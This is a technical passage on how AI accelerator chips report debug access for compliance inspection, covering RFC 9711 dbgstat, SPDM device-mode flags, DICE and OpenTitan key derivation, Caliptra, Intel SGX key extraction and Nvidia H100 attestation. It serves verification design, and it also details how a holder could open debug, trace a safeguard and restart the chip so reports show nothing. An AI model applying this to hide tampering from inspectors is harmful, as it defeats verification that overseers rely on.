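Since every unlock needs a signature on a new challenge, whoever signs can record the date, the chip's identifier, the permissions, and who asked for each one. Nothing that happens to the chip can delete this record, including the reset that returns the lifecycle claim to Secured, the erasure of the keys, and the destruction of the chip. An inspector who doubted an accelerator's reports could ask the maker whether anyone had ever received permission to open it.

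Arm's protocol does not require the signer to keep a log, and how complete a log could be depends on where the signing takes place. In one example from Arm's debug specification, a technician connects diagnostic equipment to a device while a cloud service generates the token. Such a service handles every request, so it can log them all. In another example, a software developer has a certificate for one device and keeps the signing key locally. The maker can record that it issued the certificate, but the developer can then open the device any number of times without the maker knowing.

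The entries can also be wrong about which chip was opened. The specification does not cover how the chip's identity is proved to the engineer's computer, so a dishonest engineer could send the signer one chip's identifier with another chip's challenge. The signer can prevent this by using a certificate limited to the stated identifier, because any other chip will reject it.

A log is useful only if the signer is honest and its key is safe. A thief with the key won't add entries to the maker's log. A maker could also leave out an unlock that its own government had asked for, which matters a good deal for AI accelerators because the maker may be based in one of the countries whose compliance is in question. The log also covers only openings that use the signature, so it misses a technician who gets past the signature check with an induced fault or probes the wires directly.

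An inspector can still compare the log with the chip's reports. If a chip reports 0x4000 and the log shows no authorisation for it, somebody has signed an authorisation without recording it, stolen a key, or found a way to open the chip without a signature. Any of these would justify a visit. The comparison works only if the verifier happens to request a report while the session is open.

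## What a report says about the present and about the past

An engineer may have closed a chip's debug interface and gone home long before a verifier asks for a report. What the verifier can still learn depends on the period that the chip's debug flag covers. A flag might mean any of these:

- Debug is open now.
- Debug has been open at some point since the chip last started.
- Debug has been open at some point since manufacture.

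A holder could take an accelerator to a laboratory, open debug, close it again, and restart the chip before returning it to the rack. A flag that reports only the current debug state would then be unset, as would one that resets at every restart. Only a flag that covers the whole period since manufacture can record that debug was opened.

A flag is sticky if it stays set after the condition that set it has ended. Some sticky flags stay set until the next reset, and others, called lifetime flags here, stay set for the life of the chip. The optimistic argument works only with a lifetime flag. Of the two standard formats an accelerator is likely to use, one has no place for such a flag and the other makes it optional.

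### The five levels of dbgstat

The debug field that Lundblade and colleagues define for the Entity Attestation Token, in the internet standard RFC 9711, has the name dbgstat. It takes one of five values:

| Value | Name | What it means | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enabled | At least one debug facility is open now, even if it is only the manufacturer's own diagnostic hardware | Anything |
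| 1 | Disabled | Every debug facility is closed now | Debug was open earlier, perhaps an hour ago |
| 2 | Disabled since boot | Every facility is closed and has been since the chip started | Debug was open before the last start |
| 3 | Disabled permanently | As for 2, and no user or developer can ever open debug, although the manufacturer can | The manufacturer opened debug before the last start |
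| 4 | Disabled fully and permanently | Nobody can open debug again | Debug was open before the permanent closure |

Each level above "disabled" includes the guarantees of the levels below it. A chip that qualifies for a 2 could therefore accurately report a 1 ("disabled"), and a simple chip that keeps no record of its current run must report a 1. The definition of "disabled" expressly allows debug facilities that "were enabled in the past".

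"Disabled permanently" is the status name most likely to mislead. It means that users and developers can't debug the chip, but the manufacturer still can, and the report has to include a claim that identifies the manufacturer. If the manufacturer opens an accelerator on Monday and restarts it on Tuesday, the chip's report on Wednesday can still correctly give the status as 3, the value for "disabled permanently".

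Value 4 comes closest to being evidence about the past. If a verifier knows that the maker burned the relevant fuse before selling the chip, the verifier can rule out any authorised debug session since then. But the claim doesn't include the date the fuse was burned. Somebody could study a chip through its debug port for a month, close the port permanently, and then send a claim with value 4. Makers also have a reason to avoid this level, since it leaves them no debug access to chips that fail in the field.

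None of the format's five values records that a chip was opened during an earlier boot, and the format does not let anyone add a sixth. The values are meant to give a coarse description that every verifier can read in the same way. The specification suggests that a maker who finds this description inadequate send its own claim alongside it. Some makers instead use fewer values, and Nvidia uses only two of the five.

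The claim covers both hardware ports and privileged software that can inspect memory across the whole system, so a 0 alone does not show which is involved. An administrator who leaves a powerful software debugger running could cause a 0 on a chip with nothing plugged into its debug port.

### Parts of the chip that the claim leaves out

An accelerator contains several processors, and its report can have a submodule for each. Under the rules set by Lundblade and colleagues, a submodule does not inherit debug status from any other part of the report. If the main module has a dbgstat of 4 and the security processor's submodule has no dbgstat, the verifier cannot determine the debug status of the security processor, which may be the part that signs the report. Even when a single debug port reaches the whole chip, each submodule is supposed to repeat that port's status, because the verifier has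 no other way to determine that the status applies there.

A missing claim means only that the chip hasn't reported its debug status. A verifier can't infer "disabled" from it, because every claim in the format is optional and a chip with debug open can leave this one out.

Industry groups can make dbgstat mandatory. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, which data-centre operators and suppliers wrote for equipment that includes accelerators, does so. The verifier is then guaranteed a value, but that value may be 1, which leaves open whether debugging was enabled earlier in the current run. The profile's sample report also labels the value 2 "disabled", whereas under RFC 9711 "disabled" is 1 and 2 means "disabled since boot". An engineer who copied the sample could build a chip that sends a 2 after a debug session in the same run, falsely reporting that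 debugging had been disabled since boot.

### The device-mode measurement in SPDM

The other format does have a lifetime flag. This format comes from DMTF, an association of technology companies that writes standards for managing hardware. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4.0, describes how one piece of hardware can check another, as a server might check an accelerator plugged into it. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have since published the family of specifications as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

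The server requests measurements and includes a 32-byte nonce if the answer must be signed. The device replies with numbered blocks, each describing one thing, such as its firmware or its hardware configuration. Block 254 (0xFE in hexadecimal) is reserved for the device mode. The device must send this block as plain bits, not as a hash, so a verifier can read each flag separately.

The block has four fields of four bytes each. Two concern the operational mode, which resembles Arm's lifecycle states: manufacturing, validation, normal operation, recovery, return (RMA) and decommissioned. Unlike the lifecycle claim in Arm's PSA reports, this list has its own entry for the return state. The other two fields concern debug, and version 1.4.0 defines five bits for them:

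| Bit | Meaning when set | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-invasive debug is active | Now |
| 1 | Invasive debug is active | Now |
| 2 | Non-invasive debug has been active | This reset cycle |
| 3 | Invasive debug has been active | This reset cycle |
| 4 | Invasive debug has been active at least once | Since the device left manufacturing mode |

The optimistic argument depends on bit 4, a flag that can be set only after the device leaves manufacturing mode. This restriction is sensible because factory testing would otherwise set the flag on nearly every chip.

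Non-invasive debug has no lifetime bit. If a maker defines non-invasive debug as Arm does, it includes tracing which instructions a processor runs. A holder could trace an accelerator's safeguard in operation, learn how it decides what to block, and restart the chip. After the restart, every debug bit would be 0, even on a device that supports all five.

### Whether a device has to report any of this

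The SPDM standard doesn't require a device to report its device mode. A device can follow the standard without offering measurements, or offer them without being able to sign them. If it does offer measurements, it can leave out the device mode. DMTF requires only that a device use the number 254 for the device mode block if it supports one, and a request for an unsupported block produces an error.

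The device can also support some of the flags and not others. Each pair of fields in the block therefore has one field for capabilities, which shows the flags that the device is able to report, and one for their current values. A verifier has to read the two together:

| Capability bit 4 | State bit 4 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The device doesn't report its lifetime debug history |
| 1 | 0 | The device has no record of invasive debug since manufacture |
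| 1 | 1 | Invasive debug has been active at least once since manufacture |

A device that supports only the first four flags has a capabilities value of 0x0F, and one that supports all five has 0x1F. Either can have a state of 0x00, so a verifier that checks only the state will treat a chip that keeps no lasting record of debugging like one whose record shows none.

The timing of measurements can also make the flags unreliable. Some devices can't take fresh measurements on request and may return values collected at their last start. If the verifier insists on fresh ones, DMTF requires a reset before the server asks again. That reset clears the two "this reset cycle" flags, so the verifier can choose between a possibly outdated answer and a current one in which only bit 4 still covers the earlier run.

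Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists the measurements that one of the company's network adapters reports about itself. Nvidia opens debug functions on this adapter with signed files called tokens, and measurement 14 has two bits for each of three types of token. The first bit is set if somebody has applied the token since the last reset, and the second if the token is in use now. The first bit is a useful sticky flag, but the measurement has no lifetime bit, so a restart returns it to its reference value, in which every bit is clear. A second table on the same page lists measurement 14 as reserved, with every bit set. A verifier that applied the wrong table would conclude that every token was in use.

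*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a way to combine the two standard formats by putting SPDM measurements from devices such as GPUs inside an Entity Attestation Token. The draft lists device mode as a measurement type, but it numbers the blocks from 1 to 239, and SPDM's device-mode block is always number 254. Read strictly, the draft excludes that block, which contains the lifetime flag. This is probably an oversight that a later version will fix, but software written from the current draft could reject or drop the block.

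### Twelve days in the life of an accelerator

Suppose an accelerator starts normally on day 1. On day 10, an engineer with a valid authorisation opens invasive debug and closes it later that day without restarting the chip. The operator restarts the accelerator on day 11, and a verifier requests a report on day 12. The table shows what a truthful report in each format would contain if the verifier requested one at each point. The SPDM columns give the value of the debug state field.

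| Moment | dbgstat | SPDM, bits 0–3 supported | SPDM, bits 0–4 supported | Token bits as on the ConnectX-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, after starting | 2 (disabled since boot) | 0x00 | 0x00 | Both clear |
| Day 10, debug open | 0 (enabled) | 0x0A | 0x1A | Applied and in use |
| Day 10, debug closed | 1 (disabled) | 0x08 | 0x18 | Applied |
| Day 11, after the restart | 2 (disabled since boot) | 0x00 | 0x10 | Both clear |
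| Day 12, actual report | 2 (disabled since boot) | 0x00 | 0x10 | Both clear |

Each hexadecimal value is the sum of the bits that are set. While debug is open, bits 1, 3 and 4 are set, which gives 2 + 8 + 16 = 26, or 0x1A. Closing debug clears bit 1 and the restart clears bit 3, which leaves the 16 from bit 4.

Only the device with the lifetime flag gives a different report on day 12 than on day 1. Nobody has forged the reports in the other columns, and no part of the chip has malfunctioned.

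If the manufacturer were the only party able to open this accelerator, its dbgstat values would be 3, 0, 1, 3 and 3, in that order. The value 3, "disabled permanently", would disappear on day 10 and return after the restart. If the engineer had used only non-invasive debug, the device with all five SPDM flags would show 0x05 during the session, 0x04 after it, and 0x00 from day 11.

Assuming a day between closing debug and restarting favors the verifier, because the holder decides when to restart and can do it within seconds. In some designs, such as Arm's Runtime Security Engine, closing debug involves a reset. The row in which debug is closed but the chip still has a record of the session then never occurs, and the evidence lasts exactly as long as the session.

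### What a restart gives away

A verifier can recover some of the lost history by watching for restarts, using three optional claims in the Entity Attestation Token. The uptime claim gives the number of seconds since the chip started, and bootcount gives the number of times it has started. The bootseed claim is a value the chip creates at each start, so two reports with different seeds come from different runs.

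Suppose the verifier also requested a report at noon on day 9, and that both reports contain a dbgstat of 2. The seeds differ, so the chip restarted between the two reports. The report from noon on day 12 gives an uptime of 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, so the restart happened at 11 a.m. on day 11. The earlier report covers the time from day 1 to noon on day 9, and the later one covers the time since the restart. Neither provides evidence about debug during the 47 hours in between, which include the session on day 10.

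The boot count shows whether the chip had other runs in the gap. If the count has gone up by one, the gap covers only the end of the old run. If it has gone up by three, the chip has completed two whole runs that no report describes.

More frequent requests shorten the unexamined time before each restart, to at most about an hour if an accelerator that stays in its rack reports hourly. This works well against an engineer who opens debug while the machine is in the rack. But an accelerator in a laboratory can't answer a verifier's requests unless the holder connects it, so the verifier would receive no reports for a day or two and then see that the boot count had jumped. That is a fair reason to ask the operator what happened, but it is poor evidence that the accelerator was in a laboratory, since a failed power supply or a routine firmware update that took a few attempts could look the same.

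A verifier can't count on having these claims either. The Open Compute Project makes all three optional and describes optional claims in general as informational and typically impossible to verify. The boot count also needs non-volatile storage on the device, which a maker may not want to pay for.

### What a lifetime flag needs

A lifetime flag has to survive a loss of power, so the chip must keep it in non-volatile storage. An ordinary register loses its value when the power goes off, even if it keeps that value through a reset. Flash memory is non-volatile, but software can normally erase it, so a fuse is better.

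The order of events matters as much as the storage. A sound design would go like this:

1. The chip checks the engineer's authorisation.
2. It burns the fuse that records debug access.
3. It reads the fuse back to make sure that the write worked, and refuses the request if it didn't.
4. It opens the debug signals.

If the chip opened debug first and burned the fuse afterwards, the engineer could keep the flag from being set by cutting the power in between or using the new access to stop the write. If the chip burns the fuse first, a power cut before debug opens leaves the flag set although no session took place. An inspector should prefer this error because an honest operator can explain it with the maker's record of the authorisation, while a session that left no mark could go unnoticed.

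Firmware then has to read the fuse and put its value in the report. As with Arm's lifecycle claim, a debugger that controls this firmware can falsify the value during the session. Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023) describes a similar weakness in devices that start in layers, with each layer recording its measurement of the next in a certificate. Where such a certificate exists, Intel tells verifiers to use its measurements instead of those that come through SPDM, because the device's firmware answers SPDM requests and can't be trusted to measure itself. The advantage of a burned fuse over a record in memory is that once the chip restarts with clean code, the root of trust can read the fuse again and report it correctly, even if the debugger falsified earlier reports.

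Like the signer's log, the fuse misses anyone who gets into the chip without going through the unlock procedure.

A single fuse can't record a second session. If the maker debugs an accelerator during a legitimate repair in its first year, bit 4 stays set, and the holder can open the chip again in the third year without changing the report. An inspector would need to record the bit's value on delivery and after each known repair and, once it is 1, assume that the report won't show later sessions.

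A chip could count debug sessions by burning one fuse for each. With sixteen fuses, it could count sixteen sessions and would then have to refuse any more. Neither dbgstat nor the SPDM device-mode block has room for this count, so a maker would have to report it in a separate field. The Open Compute Project's profile sets aside five private claims that a maker could use for this.

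## Keys that change when debug is opened

A debugger that controls a chip's reporting firmware can change the debug flag from 1 to 0 before the chip signs the report, if the chip still has its attestation key. A stronger design derives the chip's keys partly from its debug or lifecycle state, so opening debug changes the keys and the chip can no longer sign as a production chip. SGX enclaves get different sealing keys in debug mode for much the same reason, but the input there is a software setting rather than the state of the hardware.

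### A chain of secrets

The usual construction is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), from an industry body that writes security standards, describes its first step. Each chip has a unique device secret (UDS). When the chip starts, the DICE code measures the first program, mixes the measurement with the UDS, and gives the result to that program as a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI). It then blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset. One permitted formula is:

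`CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first program))`

H is a hash and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The first program can repeat the procedure for the program after it, with its own CDI in place of the UDS:

`next secret = KDF(current secret, H(measurements of the next stage))`

A key derivation function (KDF) works in only one direction, so a program can't calculate the previous stage's secret from its own. If malware replaces the first program, the measurement changes, so the malware receives a different CDI than the genuine program would have, and every later secret changes too.

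### Where the mode enters

The general formula leaves open what to measure. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in the details with a formula for the secret behind the attestation key. In simplified notation, it is:

`next attestation secret = KDF(current attestation secret, H(code, config, authority, mode, hidden), label)`

For the first stage, the UDS takes the place of the current attestation secret. The chip joins the five inputs end to end before it hashes them, and the label is a fixed text that differs for each kind of secret. Code is a hash of the next program. Config covers security settings, authority identifies whoever may approve the chip's software, and hidden is an optional value that never appears in a certificate. Each of these four takes 64 bytes. The mode takes one:

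| Mode | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not configured | At least one security mechanism isn't configured, or no other mode fits |
| 1 | Normal | The chip is running in a secure configuration |
| 2 | Debug | The chip fails at least one condition for normal mode and isn't secure |
| 3 | Recovery | The chip is in some kind of maintenance mode |

A chip that accepts software signed with a development key could also report mode 2, so mode 2 doesn't prove that anyone opened a hardware port. Google suggests a more specific field in the config input, a byte in which each bit represents a debug port or feature. Android's rules, in a copy on the e Foundation's site, allow normal mode only if debug ports, fuses and other debug facilities are disabled. They recommend debug mode for any chip that doesn't meet all the conditions for normal mode.

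### Two derivations that differ in one byte

In this simplified example, H adds its inputs, KDF multiplies the secret by that sum and takes the remainder after division by 101, and the UDS is 37. The first program has code 12, config 4, authority 9 and hidden 0. The second program's inputs add up to 20 in both runs.

| Step | Normal, mode 1 | Debug, mode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first program's inputs | 12 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 0 = 26 | 12 + 4 + 9 + 2 + 0 = 27 |
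| First program's secret | 37 × 26 = 962, remainder 53 | 37 × 27 = 999, remainder 90 |
| Second program's secret | 53 × 20 = 1,060, remainder 50 | 90 × 20 = 1,800, remainder 83 |

The second program is identical in both runs, but it receives a different secret because the difference in the first step carries through the chain. The real functions, unlike this toy arithmetic, can't feasibly be reversed.

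On a real chip the mode would not be the only difference. Google requires the chip to determine the mode from the other inputs alone, so something else, probably the config, has to change first. That change would alter the attestation secret even without a mode byte. The byte matters more for a second secret, which protects stored data:

`next sealing secret = KDF(current sealing secret, H(authority, mode, hidden), label)`

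This formula omits code and config so that the chip can still read its files after an update. If it also omitted the mode, an engineer who opened debug and changed only the config could obtain the production key for those files.

### A new key can still have a valid certificate

Under Google's profile, the DICE code derives one key pair directly from the UDS, and the maker or its certificate authority certifies the public key. Each time the chip starts, the code derives another key pair from the new CDI and signs a certificate for it with the UDS-derived key. That certificate must include the mode. The CDI-derived key can then certify the attestation key that signs reports.

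A chip that starts in debug mode and can still read its UDS will have a different key than in normal mode, but its certificate chain will still be valid. One certificate in the chain will list the mode as 2, which means debug. A verifier that checks the signatures but not the mode will accept the chip.

The Trusted Computing Group's stricter hardware rule requires that any attempt to read the UDS while a debug port is enabled, even by DICE itself, must fail or return an unrelated value. A chip that starts with the port open then derives its keys from the wrong secret. No authority has certified the resulting public key, so the certificate chain doesn't lead back to the maker.

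The UDS must stay hidden because the mode isn't secret. An engineer who read the UDS through a debug port could calculate the production key on an ordinary computer by setting the mode to 1 in the formula.

However, software may open the port after DICE has run, when the chip may already have its production CDI in memory. Blocking the UDS doesn't protect that copy. The Trusted Computing Group leaves protecting the CDI mostly to the device's designer, who can make the chip either erase its keys before debug opens or restart in debug mode.

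### Debug flags in the certificate

The Trusted Computing Group also defines a certificate extension, DiceTcbInfo, for reporting a chip's state. The group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, gives the extension a string of flags: bit 0 means not configured, bit 1 not secure, bit 2 recovery and bit 3 debug. Several flags can apply at once, unlike Google's modes.

Each stage sets the flags in the certificate it issues for the next stage. The debug flag means that the next stage can be debugged now or once it runs. Like most values in the SPDM and Entity Attestation Token formats, it does not record earlier sessions.

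A second string, the flags mask, indicates which flags the verifier should read:

| Debug bit in the mask | Debug flag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Debug is active |
| 1 | 0 | Debug is not active |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | Unknown |
| No mask in the certificate | 1 | Debug is active |
| No mask in the certificate | 0 | Debug is not active |

The last row can mislead. If firmware never checks the debug state and sends a string of zeros without a mask, the certificate formally indicates that debug is closed.

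Any field that changes the key has to appear in the extension, so that a verifier can see why a chip with familiar firmware has an unfamiliar key. The draft also allows a stage to withhold the next stage's CDI when the chip isn't operating normally. The next stage then gets a fault instead of that secret, so it can't derive its usual key.

### OpenTitan

In OpenTitan, the lifecycle state goes into the first key that the chip derives. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the formula:

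`CreatorRootKey = KM_DERIVE(RootKey, HardwareRevisionSecret | RomHash | HealthStateMeasurement | DeviceIdentifier | SoftwareBindingValue)`

RootKey is the secret in the fuses. HealthStateMeasurement contains the lifecycle state, and also the debug mode if one state allows several debug configurations. A hardware block called the key manager does the calculation, so software never handles the root key. The chip's later identity keys are all derived from the result.

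Suppose that a production chip goes back to its maker for analysis. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the lifecycle controller, this is roughly what happens:

1. An engineer asks for the return state and supplies a 128-bit token, which is different for every chip.
2. The controller adds one to a permanent counter before it checks the token. It refuses all further changes after 24 attempts, so nobody can keep guessing.
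3. Hardware erases the owner's data from flash memory, and the controller burns the new state into the fuses.
4. The controller disables the chip's functions until someone restarts it.
5. After the restart, the debug interface and test modes work. The key manager works too, but the new lifecycle state gives it different keys.

OpenTitan added the lifecycle input partly to protect customers from the maker. Without it, the maker, which controls the token, could put a customer's chip into the return state and impersonate that customer. This protection would be useful for an accelerator whose holder and maker are on opposite sides of an agreement.

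OpenTitan's lifecycle overview says each state has its own set of keys, but the key manager's *Theory of Operation* explains that some states share an input value. This sharing does not weaken the keys as evidence that debug was opened, as long as no production state shares a value with a state that allows debug.

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for a newer version of the key manager describes an option that lets software leave the hardware inputs, including the lifecycle state, out of a key derivation. An opened chip can't use this option to recover a production key that was derived with those inputs. But if production firmware also leaves them out, the keys may be the same whether or not debug is open, so a verifier needs to know how the firmware derives its keys.

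The scheme also depends on the chip reading its state correctly. An induced fault might make the key manager treat an opened chip as a production one. OpenTitan tries to prevent this by spreading the state over twenty 16-bit words, checking the stored copy twice against the fuses, and disabling the chip if the pattern doesn't match a known state.

The counter counts every attempted lifecycle change, including failed ones, and software can read it. If firmware copied the count into signed reports, a verifier could notice an attempt made months earlier.

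### Caliptra

Caliptra, the CHIPS Alliance's security core for data-centre chips, derives its DICE keys from two secrets stored in fuses: a 512-bit seed for the UDS and 256 bits of "field entropy". The fuses hold both in obfuscated form, according to the CHIPS Alliance's boot code documentation.

The provisioning guide from the CHIPS Alliance describes two routes into debug. During manufacture, a token moves the chip into a state where debug is open, and the maker installs the UDS in that state. The maker must also install the credentials for later production unlocks then, and lock that part of the fuse bank. Once the chip is in production, an engineer needs a signature that the chip checks against public keys. The maker therefore seems to decide before the sale whose signatures can ever open debug.

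The CHIPS Alliance (2025) listed both kinds of unlock among the features of Caliptra 2.0. The alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification*, now at version 2.1, includes logic that masks debug features during a production session, and rules for translating the lifecycle controller's states into security states for the Caliptra core.

Caliptra can sign SPDM reports on behalf of the rest of the chip, according to the CHIPS Alliance's main specification. What happens to its keys during a debug session therefore determines what an accelerator's verifier receives. In a review for Microsoft that cites Caliptra, the security consultancy NCC Group (2023) listed the goal that certificates issued under debug should not chain to the identity signed by the chip's vendor.

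A chip that meets this goal could set the debug flag in its new certificates, which would help an engineer at a workbench, but a remote verifier couldn't trust the flag because it would have no proof that a genuine chip had issued the certificates. The Trusted Computing Group's rule leads to the same result for any chip that starts with its debug port open, because the chip can't read the UDS it needs to build a valid certificate chain.

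### What Intel documents about its root keys

Intel publishes less about what should happen to a processor's keys during a debug unlock. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* says that every SGX processor has two root keys, one for remote attestation and one for sealing. Intel says it generates the sealing key at random and keeps no copy. *Intel encryption technology SGX*, from heise online, reported that Intel no longer provides documentation for the attestation key, called the root provisioning key.

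Intel calls its debug-unlocked state "Red Unlocked". In August 2024, a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted both root keys. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to machines without the latest fixes and had unlocked them using vulnerabilities dating as far back as 2017. Mithril Security attributed the extraction to microcode that failed to clear the keys properly.

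A second claim, made in March 2026, concerned a wrapping key that decrypts the device-specific SGX key on Gemini Lake, a family of Pentium and Celeron processors. Intel (2026) described this as an extension of the earlier work and said that TDX was unaffected. Intel's announcement doesn't specify whether an unlocked processor is supposed to erase, replace or hide its SGX root keys.

Intel may use a replacement key in a security engine separate from SGX. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* cites an Intel document that lists a "Debug Enabled Chipset Key" among that engine's fuses. The name suggests that the engine switches to this key when debug is on, but that isn't evidence about SGX.

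If the extraction claims are right, someone who had unlocked one of these processors could obtain its production keys and try to forge reports, even if the chip's own keys later changed. Intel responded by updating its attestation service so that results for the affected platform refer to a security advisory. A verifier can learn from this that a processor model is vulnerable, but not whether anyone has opened a particular processor.

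### Admission, failed signature or silence

A verifier's evidence depends on what the chip does to its keys when debug opens:

| Design | What the verifier receives | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The chip keeps its key and sets a flag | A valid report that debug is open | Authorised repair, or a flag that also covers software debugging |
| The chip derives a new key and certifies it | A valid chain with debug mode in a certificate | The same, or a development configuration |
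| The chip derives a key that it can't certify | A report that the verifier can't tie to a genuine chip | A counterfeit, damaged fuses, or a missing or corrupted certificate |
| The chip withholds or erases its key | No report | A power cut, a network fault, a crash or a chip in storage |

The first design gives the clearest evidence when it works, because the chip has signed a statement that counts against its holder. But it works only if the debugger can't alter the flag.

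With the last two designs, using a debugger to falsely deny that the chip has been opened would be much harder, because an opened chip has no production key to sign with. But the verifier learns only that something is wrong. In a data centre with thousands of accelerators, a few will stop reporting every week for ordinary reasons, and the holder of an opened chip can give any of those reasons. A verifier that only has to decide whether to send a secret can refuse if the chip doesn't report, but an inspector trying to establish what happened to the chip needs more evidence.

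The second design combines some of the strengths of the others by recording the debug mode in the certificate and keeping the production key out of the debugger's reach. The debugger can't remove the mode without invalidating the signature, provided that an earlier stage signed the certificate and then locked away its own key. The chip must read its UDS before debug opens, so the design is better suited to a debug session started by later software than to a port that is open from reset.

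### When the chip is closed again

The formulas don't depend on whether debug was open before the current restart. If an engineer closes debug and restarts the chip with the same firmware and settings, the mode goes back from 2 to 1. In the toy example, the first program's secret goes back from 90 to 53. The chip has its old attestation key again, and its old certificates work.

According to the Open Compute Project's guidance on device identity, changing an input to a key only deactivates the old key's certificate, which becomes active again if the input returns to its earlier value. A party that wants the certificate to stay invalid must revoke it separately, which requires knowing that there was a reason to.

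A verifier that asks for a report after the restart receives a fully valid one. The changed key protects the production secrets while debug is open, but it is no better than an ordinary debug flag as evidence of whether debug was open earlier.

OpenTitan's return state is different because a chip that enters it can't go back to production. The old keys never return, so the verifier can't authenticate the chip under its old identity again. That loss would be a serious drawback if the state were used to record a temporary debug session on a working accelerator.

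A simpler way would be to include a permanent count of debug sessions in the key derivation. Google's profile has two inputs that could hold it. Putting the count in the hidden input would change both the attestation and sealing keys, so the chip would lose access to its stored data, and the count would not appear in any certificate. The config input is better because it affects only the attestation key, and the certificate has to include the underlying data. Google's suggested layout leaves 32 bytes of the config input for the maker's own use.

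With that design, an accelerator delivered with a count of 0 would have a count of 1 after its first debug session. Closing debug would return the mode to normal but leave the count at 1, so the accelerator would never produce its original attestation key again. The new key would still chain to the maker, but a verifier that had recorded the old key or the old count could tell that someone had opened debug since.

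## What AI accelerators report today

Nvidia's H100 derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, much as the DICE designs do. Nvidia's verification software also returns a debug claim for each GPU, but the claim has only two values, neither of which covers the GPU's past debug state. Outsiders also don't know what most of the GPU's signed measurements describe.

### The H100's two keys

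Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to infer much of how the H100's attestation works. They added monitoring code to the open parts of Nvidia's driver, intercepted the reports and certificates that passed through it, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. Their account is a reconstruction, and in places they couldn't tell which of the GPU's internal processors performs a given function. For example, Nvidia attributes attestation to the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but to another processor, SEC2, in its patents.

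The H100 has a Device Identity Key, which Nvidia burns into the fuses during manufacture. The key is unique to each GPU and never changes, and only SEC2 can read it. The GPU derives a separate attestation key pair when it starts:

`attestation key pair = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)`

The code in read-only memory runs first, then loads and authenticates the first piece of firmware that Nvidia can update. The GPU derives the attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of specific firmware. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key to sign reports.

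A verifier checks a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies two, for its attestation key and its identity, and the driver supplies the other three, ending with Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

The identity key certifies whatever attestation key the GPU derives, so an H100 with changed firmware could in principle have a new attestation key and still have a valid certificate chain. An inspector would also want to know whether the debug state goes into the derivation. Gu and colleagues mention only the fused secret and the firmware measurements. If those are the only inputs, the attestation key is the same whether debug is open or closed. The H100 might instead block access to the fused secret when a debug port opens, as the Trusted Computing Group requires of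 DICE chips, but Gu and colleagues don't say whether it does.

The certificate chain offers one way to record a GPU's past outside the GPU. The verifier checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. If Nvidia learned that somebody had opened a particular H100, it could revoke that GPU's certificate, and later checks would fail whatever the flags showed. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, in which case the verifier issues a warning. Nvidia's documented command-line verifier has an `--allow_hold_cert` option, which presumably lets the user accept such a GPU anyway. Both measures depend on Nvidia learning by some other means that the GPU was opened.

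### Sixty-four records without a public key to them

After checking the certificates, the verifier requests the report. According to Gu and colleagues, the report's measurement section has 64 records, each with a format code, a size and a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board. The verifier uses these versions to download two signed files of reference values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It then compares each measurement with the allowed values in those files.

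Nvidia says this comparison is meant to check both the software and the hardware state of the GPU. The reference files don't make clear what the hardware state includes, because their entries have generic names such as "Measurement_1". When a record fails to match, its number doesn't identify the component.

Nvidia's "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum. In the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports loading a modified kernel driver and finding that attestation still passed. A verifier who also cares about the driver has to check it as part of the virtual machine.

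The same reply lists fuses among the things that the GPU measures and signs. This is the most promising published detail about the H100, because a fuse can hold a permanent record. If opening debug burned a fuse, and one of the 64 records was a hash covering that fuse, the hash would change permanently. Every report after the debug session would then differ from those before it, which would effectively give the H100 a lifetime debug record.

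This would work only if the unlock procedure burns a fuse, the GPU includes that fuse in a measurement, and the verifier has an earlier or approved value to compare with. Nvidia's public descriptions don't establish any of these. A verifier also can't tell from the report whether the fuse is measured, because a hash doesn't reveal which fuses went into it.

Nvidia is more open about its network adapters than about its GPUs. Its *ConnectX-9 Measurements* has a column that explains what each entry measures. The first entry is the firmware version in four readable bytes, one for the major version, two for the minor version, and the last for the patch number. A similar table for the GPU would take Nvidia little work and would show whether any record covers debug.

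To see what an attacker would find, Gu and colleagues read a 16-megabyte range of the H100's registers directly, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, and nearly all the rest returned zero. The firewall that blocks these reads protects a customer from the server's operator, but it would also stop an inspector with access to the server from checking the report against the hardware. What the 1,042 fields do is mostly secret, and Gu and colleagues ask Nvidia to explain them.

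### A debug claim with two values

The GPU sends measurements, and Nvidia's verifier turns them into claims that a customer can use. The verifier can run on the customer's own machine or at Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims about each GPU in version 3.0, the latest version on the page. Three of them bear on the state of the hardware:

- `measres` shows whether the measurements match the reference values.
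- `secboot` shows whether secure boot, the signature check on firmware at startup, is on.
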